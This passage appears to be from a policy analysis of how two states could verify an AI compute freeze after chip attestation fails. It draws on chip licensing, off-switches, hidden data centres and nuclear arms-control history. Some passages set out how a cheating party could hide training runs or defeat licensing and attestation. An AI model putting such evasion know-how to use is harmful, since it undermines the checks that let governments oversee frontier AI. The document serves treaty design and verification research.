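Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, using an 8-bit number format and half of the chips' peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 100 times as much computation, and 100,000 H100s are 6,250 times as many chips. At the same efficiency, the time would be:

7.3 days × 100 ÷ 6,250 ≈ 0.117 days ≈ 2.8 hours

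This is nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip, about two and a half times the speed assumed for A and B. The actual time would probably be longer because 100,000 chips are harder to coordinate than 16, but it would have to be many times longer to change the conclusion.

If diplomats spent one day deciding whether to start the freeze, the 100,000 chips could perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That is enough for eight runs at MIRI's limit, or one run almost three times as large as the one that produced DeepSeek-V3. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater could complete less than a tenth of a run in a day. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs a freeze that begins within hours of a credible warning, with any debate held afterwards.

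Inspectors may not be able to start that quickly. MIRI's draft suggests teams should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. In 12 hours, 100,000 chips could finish four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP each. Unless inspectors are already on site, the first confirmation would have to come from power sensors that the other party can read remotely. Inspectors would then check the plugs and generators when they arrive.

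### Freezes built into the chips

The parties could also build the freeze into the hardware through offline licensing. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed a version that runs on firmware, the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides licensing systems into three parts: the licence, a meter that measures how much the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips, through a programme called Intel On Demand.

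*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) describes licences that limit either time or the number of operations. If verification failed, the issuer could simply stop renewing them. The advantage is that a disagreement among officials would lead to a freeze without anyone ordering one. However, the licences would have to be short. If the issuer renewed 30-day licences the day before engineers found a flaw in verification, 100,000 chips would have 29 days left, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Licences that count operations could leave less room, but they would also restrict inference unless the meter could distinguish it from training.

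The treaty would also have to settle whose approval the chips need. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the possibility of chips that work only with cryptographic approval from several parties. If A and B must both approve continued operation, either can shut down the other's data centres by withholding its signature, whereas if both must approve a shutdown, either can block it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, to prevent abuse. MIRI's draft would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely when compliance cannot be verified, but only by consensus. Both arrangements protect A from a hostile shutdown but also let A block a justified one. Requiring both parties to approve continued operation is better for a standstill if they can tolerate it, perhaps with an exception for a small reserve of chips that run essential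 services.

All of these systems share a serious weakness, because the hardware that is supposed to enforce the freeze may be the layer that broke. Petrie thought existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they had certain common security features, which the H100 appears to have. But he acknowledged that without further hardware changes, someone with physical access to the chips could attack the system. Hardware attestation may depend on some of the same features. If an attacker has learned to forge attestation reports, B has reason to worry that A can forge licences too, and Al Ramiah and colleagues already consider forgery a key risk. The two functions might use separate keys, and the licences might still be sound, but B would have to trust this until engineers had investigated.

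A stronger design would spread the check across the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes thousands of small security blocks, each of which would check for a current authorisation and block essential operations without one. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 of them would take up very little space. Defeating one block would not unlock the chip, but a design error repeated in every block might let an attacker defeat them all. The proposal is also for future generations of chips, so it would not help with the half million that A already owns. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness rating, used for measures that lack even functional prototypes.

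For the foreseeable future, a lapsed licence should not count as proof that a chip is off. It could make the freeze begin sooner, but power sensors or inspectors would still have to confirm the freeze. A remote off-switch also creates a new risk that a hacker could take control of it and shut down a country's data centres while verification was still working.

### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfectly verified freeze at declared sites would not show whether a party has chips elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but explicitly excludes undeclared computing from its scope. Power sensors have the same limitation, because inspectors can install them only at sites they know about.

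The chance of finding a hidden site depends mainly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because its cooling equipment looks too large for the building. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents can fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but a government hiding a site will try to remove these clues. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal.

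At MIRI's rate, 10,000 hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 117 days. A standstill would also make these chips more valuable to their owner. While A's declared data centres are running, the hidden chips add only 2 per cent to its stock. Once A and B have unplugged everything they declared, those 10,000 might be the only chips training a large model in either country.

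The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced worldwide to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that on the order of a million chips may be unaccounted for. That is twice A's stock in the example. Most of these chips may belong to ordinary companies that have never had a reason to report them but would have to under an AI treaty. Still, the uncertainty is large compared with the number of chips a cheater would need.

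A standstill can help with part of this problem. If inspectors confirm that every declared chip is still in place and unplugged, the parties know that nobody has moved them to a secret site. A hidden data centre would then have to use chips missing from the original declaration or smuggled in later. This is a good reason to count chips during a standstill even when power sensors already show that the data halls are switched off.

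MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents left room to train a model across many small, unregistered sites. MIRI responded by also covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of such an operation and require five times as many sites.

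A standstill at declared data centres would not cover these small sites, so the parties would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence and short-notice inspections, none of which depends on working attestation. MIRI expects that a secret network would require tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and considers it highly unlikely that all the technicians would stay silent. This is plausible, but the estimates come partly from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Governments that had just lost one layer of verification would probably want their intelligence agencies to search for such a network anyway.

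## What happened when nuclear powers kept to limits without full verification?

During three well-documented periods, each lasting roughly three to seven years, Washington and Moscow kept to nuclear limits that they could not fully verify. The most recent, under the New START treaty, is the closest to Party A and Party B's problem, because the two governments had a working verification system and lost most of it while the treaty was still in force.

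### New START without inspectors

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and set the same limits for the United States and Russia: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. Each country could count most of the other's launchers by satellite, because silos, submarines and air bases are large, but satellite images could not show how many warheads were inside a missile's nose cone. To check that, inspectors could visit bases up to ten times a year. Officers at the base told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

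The two governments agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, and on 28 February 2023 it formally suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, President Vladimir Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. The obstacle was political, so a technical fix could not have removed it. Everyone also knew that Russia had caused the breakdown, whereas A and B may never find out which party caused their attestation to fail.

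The US government called the suspension legally invalid. It stopped sharing its own data in March 2023 and stopped sending notifications about its missiles and launchers in June. But both governments said they would keep to the limits, and each now relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to check the other.

This surviving layer could still support some useful conclusions. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not engage in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. Officials could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. They thought it had probably been close to that limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number.

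Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in its last data update, in September 2022, so putting one extra missile into service could have taken it over the limit. The State Department said that even inspections and fresh data would have left some uncertainty about the exact number. It refused to certify that Russia was complying, but judged that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security.

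A and B would likewise need to distinguish between breaking the treaty and doing something dangerous. B might be unable to tell whether A had broken the treaty but still be fairly sure that A had done nothing dangerous. This is possible with warheads because a few dozen more make little difference to an arsenal of 1,550.

The restraint lasted partly because neither side had much use for extra warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that both countries had based their nuclear modernisation plans on the assumption that neither would exceed the treaty's limits. Adding warheads would have cost money and given the other side a reason to do the same. The main harm from the breakdown was uncertainty, which affected both militaries because Russia had also given up its view of American bases.

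### After the treaty expired

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and the parties had already used its one permitted extension. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The offer did not include verification.

President Trump said in October that this sounded like a good idea, but told *The New York Times* in an interview published in January that if New START expired, it expired, and he would make a better treaty. On the day it ended, he called for a new, modernised treaty instead of an extension. Six days later, Russian officials said their country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). PBS's *Russia says it will stick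 to New START's nuclear arms limits* reported that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov called this a moratorium and said Russia had reason to believe that Washington was in no hurry to abandon the limits.

The United States has made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, was asked in February about a rumoured informal deal. He said that he knew of no such agreement and that the matter was still up to the president (Hudson Institute transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026). He added that the United States was no longer bound and could put more warheads on its missiles, convert bombers back to nuclear use or reopen launch tubes on its submarines.

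Congress had already provided $62 million towards reopening the tubes, for work after 1 March 2026. Fourteen submarines each have four closed tubes, so reopening them all would add 56 launchers. The United States was at or very near the limit of 800 launchers when it last published its numbers, so the additions would probably put it over the limit unless it retired other launchers. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years.

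Diplomacy has moved slowly since then. The Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote in October that the two governments had no arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no talks on a new agreement. That month Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi, and the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called for urgent negotiations, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. At the Shenzhen summit in November, the three presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

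Neither government is publicly known to have exceeded the old limits since February, but outsiders have little way to check. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an independent 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. This figure does not show that Russia exceeded the treaty limit, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, while the estimate includes the weapons stored for bombers.

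Some of the rules that supported national intelligence ended with the treaty. Article X had forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other technical monitoring. The US government also had to certify each year that its monitoring was good enough, and to tell the Senate if Russia seemed to be preparing to break out of the limits. *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't*, from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that these duties applied only while the treaty was in force and urges Congress to restore them.

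A drafter could avoid this problem by making the ban on interference and the duty to report at home outlast the main treaty. If A and B's treaty lapsed during a standstill, each would still want the other's power sensors left alone.

### SALT II and the encrypted missile tests

President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited missile launchers and heavy bombers, with lower ceilings for missiles carrying several warheads. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Both governments observed most of it anyway. President Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, said in May 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. By 1985 his administration was calling this policy interim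 restraint.

Because SALT II was never ratified, its required reductions never took effect. The Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers when it signed and would have had to cut to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so it could keep 254 that the treaty would have removed. The informal arrangement worked more like a freeze, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding even 2,504.

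SALT II had no on-site inspections, so each side monitored the other with satellites, radar and listening posts. The United States lost two important listening posts in early 1979, when the revolution in Iran closed them. The posts had collected telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. SALT II allowed encryption of telemetry except where it impeded verification, and the two governments never agreed on which encryption did so.

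The dispute over encryption made it almost impossible to settle whether the Soviet SS-25 was a new type of missile. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if certain features, including the weight it could carry, differed by more than 5 per cent from those of an older type. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a version of the old SS-13, while the Reagan administration said it was a second new type and therefore forbidden. Telemetry was the best evidence of how much the missile could carry, but the Soviet Union was encrypting much of it. Soviet negotiators reportedly asked which measurements the Americans needed, but an answer would have revealed what US intelligence could intercept.

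B might be in the same position if it suspected A of a hidden training run. To make the accusation convincing, it might have to reveal how it monitors A's power use or who its sources are inside A's laboratories. A treaty can avoid some of this by listing in advance the measurements each party must leave readable, so that nobody has to explain why a missing measurement matters.

Restraint was easy for the United States at first, because the ceilings were above what it planned to deploy. By 1985 it had 1,190 launchers for missiles with several warheads, against a ceiling of 1,200. The next new submarine carried 24, which would have raised the total to 1,214. Reagan retired an older submarine with 16 launchers, which brought the total down to 1,198. The sacrifice was fairly small, since the old submarine dated from the 1960s, but the United States would soon face more such choices as it added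 new bombers and submarines.

Citing Soviet violations, Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would base decisions about its strategic forces on the Soviet threat and no longer on the SALT limits. In November the Air Force deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, which took the United States over SALT II's combined ceiling of 1,320. The treaty had never entered into force, and would have expired at the end of 1985 if it had. The Soviet government said in December 1986 that it would keep to the limits for the time being.

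The Reagan administration cited Soviet violations as its reason for ending the policy, and some of the complaints were serious. But it had accused the Soviet Union of violations as early as January 1984 and kept the policy for almost three more years. It probably matters that the policy ended just as the ceilings began to interfere with American plans.

A limit on AI computing could become uncomfortable much sooner. A party with chips due next spring might accept a freeze this winter but object to it in April. If A and B expect to rely on goodwill while they repair attestation, they should check when each one's next large delivery or training run is due.

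### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium on nuclear tests had much less verification. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The British made a similar offer. The Americans hurried to finish their planned tests, and 37 of the 77 they carried out in 1958 took place in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped too.

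The three governments had not agreed on how to verify any of this. Their scientists had met that summer and sketched a worldwide network of about 170 land stations to detect explosions, but nobody built it. Existing instruments could easily detect big tests in the atmosphere. Small underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes, and in 1959 American physicists showed that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could muffle the shock.

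The parties had not agreed on exactly what the moratorium banned. While it was in force, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out 35 experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT. The Eisenhower administration decided that these were not nuclear tests. This may have been reasonable, but the Soviet government had no say in the definition.

The moratorium's legal basis was weak from the start and became weaker. In December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing after the end of the year, although it would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960 and had tested three more by the end of April 1961. Soviet officials argued that a NATO country was gaining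 experience while the Soviet Union was not testing. An AI standstill between two governments would face the same complaint if a third country allied to one of them had enough chips to train a large model.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about nine weeks, including one of 50 megatons, the largest explosion anyone has ever made.

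Part of the preparation is well documented. On 10 July, 53 days before the first test, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of weapons scientists that tests would resume, according to the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov. Sakharov passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests at dinner. A series of this size probably required much earlier work, as President John F. Kennedy's administration believed, but it is harder to say when that work began or when Khrushchev decided to resume testing. US-Soviet relations had been deteriorating since the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and the crisis over Berlin was at its height.

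American intelligence gave Kennedy little warning of this. In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told him that the Soviet Union could have tested secretly but that there was no evidence it had. The panel was looking for hidden explosions, but the real danger was preparation for open tests, and the moratorium did not forbid preparation.

The United States was partly ready. It tested underground on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet series began, but took 236 days, until 25 April 1962, to test in the atmosphere over the Pacific. Kennedy explained in a March speech that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

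How far this delay set back the United States is debatable. The United States had conducted more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before the moratorium, so the halt in testing had also protected its lead. But the Soviet Union chose when to resume, so it could have its designs, bombs and crews ready for that date.

A party to an AI standstill could prepare in much the same way. While its chips were unplugged, it could collect training data, write code, plan a training run and test parts of it on small machines that the treaty does not cover. Even a perfectly verified freeze would not prevent this, and the run could start within hours of the freeze ending. If only A prepared, B would lose time even though A had broken no rule.

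The US Senate tried to reduce this risk when it approved the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for several safeguards, including keeping atmospheric test facilities ready in case the Soviet Union resumed testing. The AI equivalent would be to let both parties openly keep a staff and a tested plan for restarting. This would make a freeze less one-sided, but also easier for either party to leave.

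### Does unverified restraint bind only the honest party?

Kennedy's promise reflects the main objection to trusting a standstill that nobody can fully check. If one government stops and the other only claims to have stopped, the honest one alone gives something up, and it may not find out until it is too late to catch up.

Critics of New START made the same complaint. Mast (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that the treaty had constrained the United States while Russia violated it. Yeaw said at the Hudson Institute that restraint had to be reciprocal to bring mutual benefit. His biggest complaint about New START was that China had built up its forces without any limit while the United States accepted one. A bilateral AI freeze could draw the same objection about a third country even if both parties fully complied.

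Yeaw also applied the argument to today's voluntary restraint on nuclear testing. He said that China secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and muffled it, citing a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. China denies it. Yeaw used the allegation to support Trump's plan to resume American testing on an "equal basis". Restraint can therefore break down over a suspected violation that the public cannot confirm, whether or not it happened.

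Without full verification, limits also constrain open governments more, because a free press, an inquisitive legislature and employees who can safely complain make violations harder to hide. For the same reason, whistleblower programmes would probably reveal more about the more open party.

These are good reasons to be wary, but they do not show that an honest party should always refuse. National intelligence can limit how much a rival gains by cheating. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the US government reached its conclusion about Russia's warheads from intelligence, without any inspections. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford University's CISAC, distinguishes between limits that satellites can monitor with fairly high confidence and the warhead limit, which is harder to monitor. A hidden Russian expansion large enough to change the military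 balance would have involved many missiles, bases and people, and would probably have left traces.

An honest party may also gain from a freeze when its rival is better placed to expand. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators for New START, warned Congress in February that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began to expand its arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. On this view, staying within the limits would protect the United States even if it was unsure whether Russia was one or two missiles over.

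This reasoning favours a freeze more clearly for B than for A. A can usually outrun B, so B gains more if both really stop. A might accept a freeze because it fears what B could build in secret, or fears the models themselves. But if A believes that a short lead would let it win permanently, mutual interest will not restrain it for long. Similarly, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that monitoring agreements are most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

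How much doubt to accept is also partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical measurement. The two governments did not agree, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

A and B would face similar arguments over the smallest hidden training run that their surviving verification layers must be able to detect. An opponent of the freeze could always describe a smaller run that would go undetected. The parties could agree on a minimum size before any layer fails, when neither knows which of them will want more proof.

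### How missiles differ from training runs

National intelligence agencies had months or years to notice a serious change in missile forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed arsenals by fully loading every missile and bomber, but much of this would take a long time. The table compares some of the Federation's estimates with AI activities, using building times for data centres from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

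| Activity | Rough time needed | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loading nuclear weapons onto US bombers | Days or weeks | Movement between bombers and weapons stores |
| Adding warheads to US submarine missiles | Many months | Submarines returning to port in turn |
| Reloading 50 empty US missile silos | Several years | Work at known silos |
| Building a very large data centre | About 4 to 12 months | Construction and power equipment |
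| A's 10²⁶ FLOP run on all its chips | Nearly 6 days | Customers losing service |
| A's 10²⁶ FLOP run on a tenth of its chips | About 58 days | Perhaps nothing, if the other chips stay busy |

Building data centres resembles the missile cases because it is slow and visible. Training on existing chips is closer to loading the bombers, except that the chips do not have to move. Daley calls a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event because it needs chips, power and coordination, and he expects it to leave evidence before the model is finished. This is plausible for a run that takes over a whole data centre, but less so for a run on 50,000 of A's chips that were already drawing power for customers.

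A small violation could also matter more under an AI treaty than under New START. If Russia deployed 3 per cent more warheads than New START allowed, it would have about 46 extra, and the balance with the United States would hardly change. If A secretly used 3 per cent of its chips for training, it would be using 15,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed assumed for A and B, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 193 days, or reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days. A would then have a complete forbidden model, even though it had used only a small share of its chips to train it.

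Discovering a violation afterwards would help less with AI than with missiles. An inspector who finds too many warheads can ask the owner to remove them and then count again. Daley warns that if a regime detects a training run only after the model has been trained and copied, it provides information but no warning.

The three nuclear cases therefore support a short period of unverified restraint for AI much better than a long one. If A and B unplugged the chips, their position would be closer to that of the missile watchers, because A's and B's intelligence agencies could look for power use and movement at sites that should be idle.

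## What happened when states were paid to freeze a programme?

Washington and Moscow kept to their limits in return only for each other's restraint, but other governments offered North Korea and Iran fuel, reactors or money to freeze their nuclear work. In 2021 Iran also agreed to a stopgap for broken verification, the closest precedent for Party A and Party B. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, did the checking in all three cases.

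### North Korea's frozen reactors

A nuclear reactor makes plutonium in its fuel, and a reprocessing plant can separate that plutonium for use in bombs. In 1994 North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon with an electrical capacity of 5 megawatts, a reprocessing plant nearby, and two reactors of 50 and 200 megawatts under construction. In the *Agreed Framework* (1994), signed with the United States on 21 October, it promised to stop all operation and construction at these facilities within a month.

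In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less useful for making bomb material, and supply heavy fuel oil until the first one was finished. NTI gives their total capacity as about 2,000 megawatts and the target date as 2003. Oil deliveries would start with 150,000 tons by October 1995 and continue at 500,000 tons a year. Under the agreement, the oil was meant to replace lost energy. The offer was generous by that measure, since the three frozen reactors would have had a combined capacity of 255 megawatts and only the smallest had ever run.

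The freeze was fairly simple to check. An idle reactor, like an unplugged chip, is easy to recognise, because a running one gives off heat. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon, sealed equipment and installed cameras. American and North Korean technicians packed about 8,000 spent fuel rods into canisters, which the inspectors also sealed. The rods were the most urgent thing to watch because they held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

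The inspectors could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes a freeze first, later a full accounting of nuclear material, and finally dismantling. North Korea did not have to allow the full accounting until a significant part of the light-water reactor project was complete, so any delay in building the reactors also delayed verification. The IAEA expected the accounting to take three or four years.

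The reactors fell far behind schedule. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build them, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO). The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* describes KEDO as the body for implementing the whole agreement. Talks stopped for months after a North Korean submarine carrying commandos ran aground in South Korea in 1996. KEDO signed the main construction contract only in December 1999 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. The oil often arrived late because Congress had to approve the money each year and many members disliked the deal. North Korea complained about the delays and threatened more than once to end the freeze.

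North Korea had meanwhile started on another route to a bomb, uranium enrichment, which the inspectors at Yongbyon had no means of seeing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, and highly enriched uranium can fuel a bomb without the need for a reactor. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department until 2000, later said that US officials had known since 1998 that North Korea was cheating in this way.

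US officials did get into one undeclared site, at Kumchang-ri, where they suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor under a mountain. North Korea asked for $300 million for access, and admitted an American team in May 1999 after the United States had promised more food aid. The team found empty tunnels unsuited to a reactor. The visit settled that suspicion, but paying for access one site at a time is a poor way to search a whole country for hidden facilities.

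In October 2002 a US diplomat, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials about enrichment. Washington said they admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. On 14 November KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments, starting in December. North Korea announced the end of the freeze on 12 December, broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. They left on 31 December, 47 days after KEDO's decision. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It restarted the small reactor in February, said later that year that it had reprocessed all the fuel rods, and tested a bomb in 2006.

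The payments had bought eight years without plutonium production at Yongbyon. The two larger reactors, which together might have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, never ran. But it is hard to defend paying a government that is secretly breaking its promises, and North Korea had promised to take steps towards implementing an earlier declaration that banned enrichment.

Still, stopping the oil probably made matters worse in the short run. The fuel rods were ready for reprocessing within months, while enrichment was a slower route to a bomb, and outsiders first saw a working North Korean enrichment plant in 2010. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by keeping its obligations separate. If B suspected A of hiding chips, B would usually do better to pursue that suspicion while A's declared chips stayed unplugged.

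### Iran's six-month freeze

Iran and six world powers agreed on the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) in Geneva on 24 November 2013. Iran had been enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent. Bombs usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the effort of reaching that level goes into the earlier stages. Under the plan, Iran stopped enriching above 5 per cent, diluted or converted its 20 per cent stock, and installed no more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also halted important work on a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium.

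Iran could keep enriching to 5 per cent, so this was only a partial freeze. It was practical because the checks became stronger at the same time. Inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and could visit the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. A and B would have weaker checks than before, which gives them a reason to prefer a complete halt.

The main payment was $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen oil revenue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*. Iran received it in eight instalments between February and July 2014, six of $550 million and two of $450 million. The two smaller instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran was diluting its 20 per cent uranium on schedule. Paying in instalments gave Iran a reason to keep complying and limited what the other governments would lose if it stopped.

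In a fact sheet archived by The American Presidency Project, the White House promised to revoke the relief if Iran broke its commitments. It expected Iran to gain another $1.5 billion or so from the suspension of sanctions on gold, cars and petrochemicals, but estimated that the remaining oil sanctions would cost Iran about $30 billion over the six months. The relief was small by comparison, so Iran's main incentive was probably the prospect of a final agreement that would lift the rest of the sanctions.

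The first term ran from 20 January to 20 July 2014, and The Iran Primer's *Geneva Deal I* notes that the parties could renew it by mutual consent. They extended it in July and again in November, and both sides took on additional commitments each time, according to the Arms Control Association. Iran received about $700 million a month during the extensions. The plan stayed in effect for nearly two years, about four times its original term, until the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), replaced it on 16 January 2016.

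US Secretary of State John Kerry said in November 2014 that both sides had carried out their commitments, according to the Arms Control Association. There had been a small dispute that month after the IAEA reported that Iran had started feeding uranium gas into an advanced type of centrifuge it had not used this way before. Some American analysts called this a violation and Iran called it ordinary research, but Iran stopped after US officials raised it. The next renewal was less than three weeks away, which probably helped settle the dispute.

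Short terms gave both governments a regular chance to ask for changes without ending the arrangement. They also gave opponents in Washington and Tehran a series of dates to campaign around, and members of Congress tried to pass new sanctions while the talks continued. The renewals succeeded because both governments still wanted the larger deal.

### Recordings the inspectors could not see

Iran's 2021 arrangement had a similar deadline, but the parties agreed on much less. The United States had left the JCPOA in 2018, and Iran began dropping its own commitments a year later. On 15 February 2021, Iran told the IAEA that it would end the deal's additional monitoring in eight days, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had warned that the agency might later be unable to recover the knowledge it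 needed to resume work.

In Tehran on 21 February, Grossi agreed on a technical understanding for up to three months. The cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and the IAEA could not look at them. This was meant to preserve "continuity of knowledge", the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been since the last check. If Iran returned to the JCPOA, the inspectors could open the recordings and compare them with its declarations.

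The two sides put the details in an annex that they did not publish. Davenport (2021) reports in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement* that Iran's atomic energy organisation publicly said it would hand over the data if the United States fully lifted sanctions within three months, and erase the data otherwise. The IAEA's records therefore depended on a sanctions negotiation that it did not control.

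The recordings also had gaps from the start. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants regularly but lost the right to daily access on request, according to *IAEA's monitoring deal with Iran that expires on June 24*, a Reuters explainer in Lincoln Daily News. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), a Washington research group, noticed that Iran was testing centrifuges in a workshop the JCPOA did not list. The cameras therefore probably did not cover it.

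The understanding did not freeze Iran's programme either. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent on 17 April 2021, less than two months into the first term.

On 24 May Grossi and his Iranian counterpart extended the arrangement by one month (IAEA, 2021). Grossi said the data would remain in the agency's custody at each site (World Nuclear News, *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June*, 2021). The extension expired without a reply from Iran. The next day, Grossi told the IAEA's Board of Governors that an immediate response was vitally important (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran on Past Nuclear Activities*, 2021).

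The lapse did less damage than it might have. Iran did not carry out its threat to erase the data, and the cameras continued to record for almost another year. But the instruments needed servicing every three months, and without an agreed schedule the IAEA had to keep asking for access. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told the Board in September 2021 that Iran's failure to respond was seriously compromising the record. Iran allowed the servicing after he visited Tehran again that month.

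### How the record was lost

The first serious break in monitoring came at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts. An incident there in June 2021, which Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage, damaged some of the IAEA's cameras and destroyed data. The agency could not install replacements until December. It explained in a June 2022 report that it was never certain whether Iran had produced anything in between.

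On 8 June 2022, Iran told the IAEA to remove the monitoring equipment installed under the JCPOA. The IAEA's Board censured Iran the same day for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Over three days, inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring systems and stored them with the recordings under seal in Iran.

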